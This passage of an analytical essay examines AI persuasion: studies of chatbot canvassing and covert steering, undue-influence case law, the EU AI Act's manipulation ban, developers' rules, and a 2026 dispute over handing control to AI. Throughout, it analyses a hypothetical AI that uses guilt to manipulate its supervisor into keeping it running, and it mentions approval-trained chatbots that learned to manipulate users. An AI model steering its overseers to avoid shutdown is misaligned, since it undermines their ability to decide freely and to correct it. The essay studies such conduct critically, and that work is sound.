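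The election result is weak evidence by itself, since a party can lose for many reasons and might have lost by more without the advertisements. Most of the money also went on advertising, which can't answer a voter's doubts as a chatbot can. Tadepalli's figures on chatbots that canvassed by text message are more informative. In one campaign, only 1.7 per cent of the targeted voters replied, and 10 to 20 per cent of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. That is about two or three in every thousand targeted voters. Even if the chatbot changed the minds of a fifth of them, it would win over three to seven of every 10,000 voters it contacted.

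Political scientists separate receiving a message from accepting it, and most experiments on AI test only acceptance. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) considers both. According to Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, it estimated that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with AI, compared with $100 by traditional methods. The saving is modest because, although AI can write arguments for almost nothing, a campaign still has to pay to reach people. Simon argues that getting people's attention is difficult, and that changing a view they already hold is harder still.

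A field experiment supports the point about attention. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots. One chatbot argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally, without saying so. After eight weeks, it had shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation, which shifted attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the effects were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

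This is the best evidence so far against the worry that small, hidden influences add up over many conversations. But it covers only economic policy, which few people chat about every day. The supervisor's AI would have many more chances to influence her, because it reports to her each evening on the machines it might try to keep running.

Trust is another part of the explanation. Tadepalli points out that people in experiments volunteer their time, probably don't hold their views very strongly, and treat the AI as a reliable source by default. People don't give anonymous social media accounts the same trust. In OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations that used its models, in 2024, none of the five scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such operations spread, and many used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts. People may also object to campaigns using AI to persuade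 them. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, note that most studies force people to receive the message and ignore whether they consider this use of AI legitimate.

Outside the laboratory, people also hear opposing arguments. A voter may talk to a chatbot one day and her sister the next, and if opposing political parties both use AI, their efforts may cancel out. AI could then change many voters' minds while hardly changing the election result, so a stable result doesn't show that nobody was persuaded.

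In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an analysis for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) places current AI somewhere between an average person and an average professional at persuasion, in a broad sense that includes building relationships and holding attention. Linch gives more weight to the lack of visible effects in the world than to the experiments, but admits to moderate uncertainty.

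Linch also describes an exception, in which researchers in Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. The accounts were better at changing minds than about 98 per cent of human users. OpenAI had placed the same model, GPT-4o, at about the 78th percentile by having contractors rate its written arguments. The Zurich accounts lied freely, and one posed as a victim of rape. Ethical rules normally prevent researchers from testing such methods, so experiments may understate what a dishonest persuader could do. But people on that forum have already offered their attention and said they are willing to change their minds, so the exception fits the sceptics' explanation quite well.

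A stronger reply is that an AI may not need to compete for attention. People ask assistants they already trust about their work, health and marriages, with no opponent in the conversation. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* adds that an AI could also target a person's allies and everything she reads, and that she might be unable to avoid AI even if she tried. Such a future system would have far more control than a campaign's chatbot, so we can learn little about it from the midterms. For now, the sceptics are right that a persuader who has to approach strangers gains much less from AI than the laboratory results suggest. Their evidence is weaker on whether a trusted assistant could change what its own users want.

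### Steering that leaves no complaint

Complaints, regrets and lost elections reveal steering that failed or that someone noticed. If an AI steers people successfully, they may have nothing to complain about, and their transcripts may look like ordinary help.

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) reports an experiment in which fifty professional analysts used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, to evaluate an advice programme for farms. The analysts had to make four decisions about method, each with two reasonable options. The researchers randomly chose which option the AI would favour and didn't tell the analysts. On average, the analysts took the favoured option 86 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent expected if the AI had no influence.

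*Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, a Romanian news report by Mediafax, gives more details. The AI had to argue without distorting the data and give way if the evidence went against it. Among analysts who had already stated a preference, 60 per cent switched when the AI favoured the other option, compared with 6 per cent when it agreed with them. Afterwards, 77 per cent used the AI's arguments in at least one of their explanations, but only 15 per cent said where the arguments came from. Fifty-two per cent thought the final recommendation reflected their own judgement more than the AI's.

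The AI had less influence on whether the analysts recommended extending the programme to all the farms. When it favoured doing so, 54 per cent of them recommended it, compared with 36 per cent when it favoured something else. The analysts may have been right to follow the AI on method too, since both options were sound and its arguments were honest. They had little reason to resist, but they heard a case for only one side, chosen at random, and many of them believed afterwards that the choice was their own.

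It took random assignment to show that the analysts' reasons would have been different if the AI had favoured the other option. One analyst's transcript would show only a sensible decision with good reasons. The supervisor's employer has the same problem. It can check her transcript for lies and guilt trips, but if it finds none, it still doesn't know what she would have decided with a neutral adviser.

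CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes a preliminary audit in which 160 Americans put the same election questions to their own ChatGPT accounts, first with memory of earlier conversations on and then with it off. With memory on, the answers leaned very slightly towards the user's party, by 0.10 standard deviations. ChatGPT recommended how to vote in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, and the slant seems to have come from what the answers emphasised. A user who saw only her own answer would have found nothing to object to and would probably have agreed with it.

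## How law and developers' rules treat steered decisions

An employer who reads the supervisor's transcript can't tell what the supervisor would have decided with a neutral adviser. Courts have long faced a similar problem when someone gives money to a priest, doctor or solicitor they trusted. They have found ways to judge agreement between unequal parties without knowing exactly what the weaker party was thinking. Their rules don't settle what valid consent is, because courts also need rules that depend on provable facts and that people can rely on in business.

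### Undue influence

English courts can set aside a contract or gift that someone obtained by undue influence. The leading modern case is the House of Lords' decision in *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge* (2001), which concerned wives who had put up their homes as security for their husbands' business debts. Lord Nicholls distinguished open pressure, such as an unlawful threat, from a second form of undue influence, in which one person has gained influence over another and takes unfair advantage of it. The second form may involve no act of persuasion, because the weaker party is already disposed to agree.

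A person who claims undue influence must normally prove it, but the court will usually infer it if she shows two facts and the other party produces no evidence against it. The first is that she placed trust in the other party, or that he had gained ascendancy over her. The second is that the transaction calls for an explanation, because their relationship doesn't readily account for it. In some relationships, including doctor and patient or solicitor and client, the court presumes that he had influence over her, so she need only show the second fact.

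Lord Nicholls pointed out that without that second requirement, the law would have to suspect every Christmas present from a child to a parent. The worse the transaction is for the vulnerable person, the stronger the explanation must be. But that person doesn't have to show harm, because a court can set aside a harmless transaction if the wrong kind of influence produced it.

A stronger party accused of undue influence usually responds by showing that the weaker party had independent advice. That may not be enough, because a person can fully understand a large gift and still make it under someone's influence. So even if an AI made sure its supervisor understood every relevant fact, that would not show that the supervisor's decision was free.

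Wills are harder to challenge than lifetime gifts. According to the law firm Sinclair Gibson, even honest advice can amount to undue influence over a lifetime gift if it was given in a relationship of influence, but undue influence over a will requires coercion. The Law Commission, the official body that reviews the law of England and Wales, said in *Recommendations to modernise wills law to promote testamentary freedom* that this is too difficult to prove because the influence often happens in private. In 2025 it proposed letting courts infer undue influence where there are reasonable grounds to suspect it. According to Macfarlanes' *Modernising wills*, the person relying on the will would then have to satisfy the court that there was none.

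### A donor who wanted to give

*Allcard v Skinner* (Allen, 2022) examines an 1887 English case in which the donor had been entirely willing. Miss Allcard was 26 when her priest introduced her to the Sisters of the Poor, an Anglican sisterhood in London. She joined, took a vow of poverty and accepted a rule of obedience. Over the next few years she gave the Mother Superior large sums and railway stock inherited from her father. She left in 1879. In 1885 she sued to recover £10,171, roughly £1.3 million in 2020 prices.

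The trial judge ruled against Allcard because she had known what she was joining and her brother, a barrister, had advised her. The Court of Appeal agreed that nobody had pressed her to join or stay, and that the Mother Superior had not gained personally. But the appeal judges found that by the time Allcard made the gifts, she couldn't seek outside advice without the Mother Superior's consent, and that when she had spoken of leaving, the Mother Superior had told her she was bound for life. The court presumed undue influence, and the Mother Superior could not disprove it. Allcard still lost because she waited six years after leaving to sue.

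A person can therefore enter a relationship freely without freely agreeing to everything she does within it. If the supervisor chose in January to rely on an AI adviser, that choice doesn't validate whatever the adviser has talked her into by June. The court held the former member's silence against her only for the years after she had left the sisterhood. Silence isn't approval, but by then she had a fair chance to object, which she had lacked inside. Later endorsement is likewise better evidence when the person is no longer under the influence she is judging.

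Allen complains that the decision gives courts little help in telling when religious influence becomes undue, and that innocent recipients may be unable to clear themselves. In a 2002 Australian case, a follower of Hare Krishna gave her family home, worth $87,000, to the founders of a community. They had told her the gift was too large and she had misunderstood the teaching about giving. The judge found no exploitation but still found undue influence.

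### What the doctrine would ask of an AI adviser

Nobody can sue an AI, so a claim would be against whoever benefited from its advice. Suppose a widow has asked a chatbot about money every day for two years, and on its recommendation she puts her savings into its developer's shares. She trusted the chatbot and the purchase calls for an explanation, so if a court treated the chatbot as her adviser, the developer would have to show that she had decided freely. It would not have to show this if she had only renewed a £10 subscription. Independent financial advice would help the developer's case, but a second opinion from the same company's chatbot would probably count for little.

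The supervisor's case fits less well, because she gave away nothing of her own. Her employer could still apply the rule by treating any decision she made on the AI's advice and in its favour as unconfirmed until she had discussed it with someone the AI hadn't influenced. The employer would not need to define manipulation or find any in the transcript. An honest AI with a good case for staying on would face the same suspicion as the Hare Krishna founders. That matters little if confirmation takes an hour, but a great deal if patients depend on the machine in the meantime.

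These cases depend on trust, but an AI might also overpower people who don't particularly trust it. One American case, *Odorizzi v. Bloomfield School District* (California Court of Appeal, 1966), deals with persuasive force of that kind. A teacher said that he had just been arrested, questioned and released on bail, and had not slept for 40 hours, when his principal and the district superintendent came to his apartment. They told him that there was no time to consult a lawyer, and that the district would dismiss him and publicise the arrest unless he resigned at once. He resigned. The charges against him later failed, but the district refused to take him back.

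The officials were entitled to begin dismissal proceedings, so the court found no duress. It did let his claim of undue influence go ahead, without deciding whether his account was true. The judge reasoned that a normal person facing extraordinary force is as badly matched as a weak person facing ordinary force. That comes close to describing a superpersuader. The judge also listed seven common signs of excessive persuasion:

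- discussion at an unusual or inappropriate time
- completion in an unusual place
- a demand to finish at once
- extreme emphasis on the dangers of delay
- several persuaders against one person
- no outside adviser on the weaker side
- statements that there is no time to consult one

An AI that chats pleasantly with the supervisor during working hours might show only the sixth sign. The signs are evidence of pressure, which a highly skilled persuader may not need. The court also described undue influence as persuasion that overcomes the will "without convincing the judgment". The supervisor's judgement was convinced, so her claim on this basis would be weak. Allcard's judgement had been convinced too, which is why the cases about trust are the better model for an AI that changes what people want.

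### The European ban on manipulative AI

Courts consider undue influence only after someone complains, and a person who is still content with her decision has no reason to complain. The European Union's AI Act forbids some manipulative systems whether or not the people they influence object. This ban, in Article 5(1)(a), applies only if every element in the table is present. The last column applies each element to the AI that tells the supervisor it wants to change her mind, says only true things and keeps mentioning the tired nurse.

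| Element | What the Act requires | The open, truthful AI |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | A subliminal technique, or a purposefully manipulative or deceptive one | Not subliminal; repeating the nurse's story to exploit guilt might be manipulative |
| Distorted behaviour | The aim or effect of materially distorting what a person or group does | Probably present if guilt made her leave it on |
| Impaired decision | An appreciably weaker ability to make an informed decision, leading to a choice the person would not otherwise have made | Doubtful if she has all the facts; stronger if the AI left out the backup system |
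| Significant harm | Actual or reasonably likely significant harm to that person or to others | Absent if the machine runs safely overnight |

The ban can still apply when an AI steers people openly, because the Act's preamble covers techniques that people know about but can't control or resist. But Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* notes that the distortion must go beyond "lawful persuasion". The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* also call for a narrow reading of the prohibitions, because violating them interferes most with other people's freedoms and brings the highest fines. A company can be fined €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

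The supervisor's AI would therefore probably be lawful under this article, mainly because of the harm requirement. An English court can set aside a gift even if it was harmless, but the European ban doesn't cover harmless manipulation. The third element is also hard to apply when an AI changes what someone wants. An AI could make someone care less about her privacy while keeping her fully informed about what she was giving up, and a company could argue that her ability to make an informed decision was intact. A neighbouring ban, Article 5(1)(b), covers the exploitation of vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, but not of a tendency to feel guilty.

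The word "purposefully" is also a difficulty, because the chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained on approval learned to manipulate users without anyone telling them to. The Commission's guidelines partly address such cases by making providers responsible for keeping systems that are reasonably likely to behave in a prohibited way off the market. For example, the provider of a general-purpose chatbot is expected to build in safeguards, restrict its use and give users control before releasing it. Consumer and data protection law still apply to systems that the ban doesn't cover.

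The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026. Two additions to Article 5 have applied since 2 December, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). One bans AI systems that make realistic sexual images of an identifiable person without that person's "freely given, specific, informed, and unambiguous consent", in the wording of Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Because consent lifts the ban, a regulator would have to decide whether a devoted user had agreed freely if a companion app persuaded her to accept such images of herself. The quoted wording doesn't include a test for deciding this.

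### What developers forbid and what they test

Developers' own rules can cover conduct that causes no significant harm. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, tells the model not to exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass people's rational agency. Claude may appeal to emotion only where the appeal is accurate and relevant. The constitution adds that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. Claude should also use only legitimate means to influence the people who oversee it. Mentioning the nurse once would pass these tests, but a tenth mention probably wouldn't, since its only use by then would be to work on the supervisor's guilt.

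The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec forbade a model from steering users in pursuit of its own agenda. They counted psychological manipulation, selective emphasis and the omission of viewpoints as steering. This rule fits the supervisor's case even better, because nobody has to decide whether guilt is a weakness or whether the nurse is relevant. The rule applies if the AI is choosing what to emphasise so that it can stay on. But it might not cover an AI that sincerely thought it was serving the hospital.

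The companies have differed more over whether to treat persuasive ability itself as a danger to measure before release:

- OpenAI made persuasion one of four tracked risks in December 2023. The most serious level was an AI that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own natural interest. OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025, and said it would deal with persuasion through the Model Spec, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.
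- Google DeepMind moved the other way. In September 2025 it added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, with a threshold for models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour substantially in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm at scale.
- Anthropic wrote in its scaling policy of October 2024 that it recognised the risk of highly persuasive models but didn't yet understand the capability well enough to include it in its commitments.

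OpenAI's choice has some merit, since a score for persuasiveness doesn't separate good explanation from manipulation. But a rule of conduct works only if the model follows it, and a developer that stops measuring how persuasive its models are will find it harder to know how much depends on their compliance. DeepMind's threshold concerns people who misuse a model on a large scale, so a model that talked one supervisor out of a single shutdown would not reach it.

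### The dispute of November 2026

In late November 2026, AI companies argued publicly about a much larger version of the supervisor's decision. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees believed humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. By her account, they reasoned that once AI could demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to give it control would be irrational or even unethical. They compared handing over control to giving up driving once autonomous cars were safer.

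Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, had written a few days earlier that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said he wanted people to have agency over the future. He called losing all control in exchange for a cure for cancer "a terrible sales pitch", in remarks quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had often advocated human control, and that Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

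In a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he favoured surrendering free will. He argued that autocrats had always promised better and faster decisions, and that people should refuse to trade self-determination for efficiency even if the promise were true. He said the same applied to government by AI. He had mixed views on letting AI do particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a drug, and thought other companies' views and products were much the same. He didn't address his February remark that in life-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI. Axios stood by its report, according to Castro's Newsweek article *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026).

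On these stated positions, the dispute was about whether people should agree to a handover of government, and nobody named in it was defending one. An agreement could be invalid even if the handover were a good idea. By the time anyone proposed it, people might have relied on AI advice for years, including advice about how reliable AI is. The power would pass to the adviser, or to the company that controls it. An English court would ask the recipient of a gift on those terms to explain it. In Allcard's case, Lord Justice Bowen said that someone with a dominant religious influence may not benefit from a follower's gift unless the follower had a full and free opportunity to take outside advice. It is unclear where a society would find outside advice if most of its experts, journalists and officials consulted the same few systems.

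People can get independent evidence of a car's safety by counting crashes, but they have no similar way to check an AI's argument that it would govern more wisely than they do. If the AI is far more persuasive than any human, their finding the argument convincing is little evidence that it is true.

Amodei demands that a legitimate democratic process decide, but voters can base their opinions on an AI's advice as easily as a supervisor can. His distinction between governing and doing tasks may also be hard to maintain if people delegate one task after another. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within 5 to 20 years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science. They could not then give informed consent to a handover, even if no AI had manipulated them. A limited trial would be easier to justify if people could still end it and some of those judging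 it had not taken their view of it from the AI. The second condition matters because people may not object to an influence while they are under it; Allcard challenged her gifts only after she had left the sisterhood.
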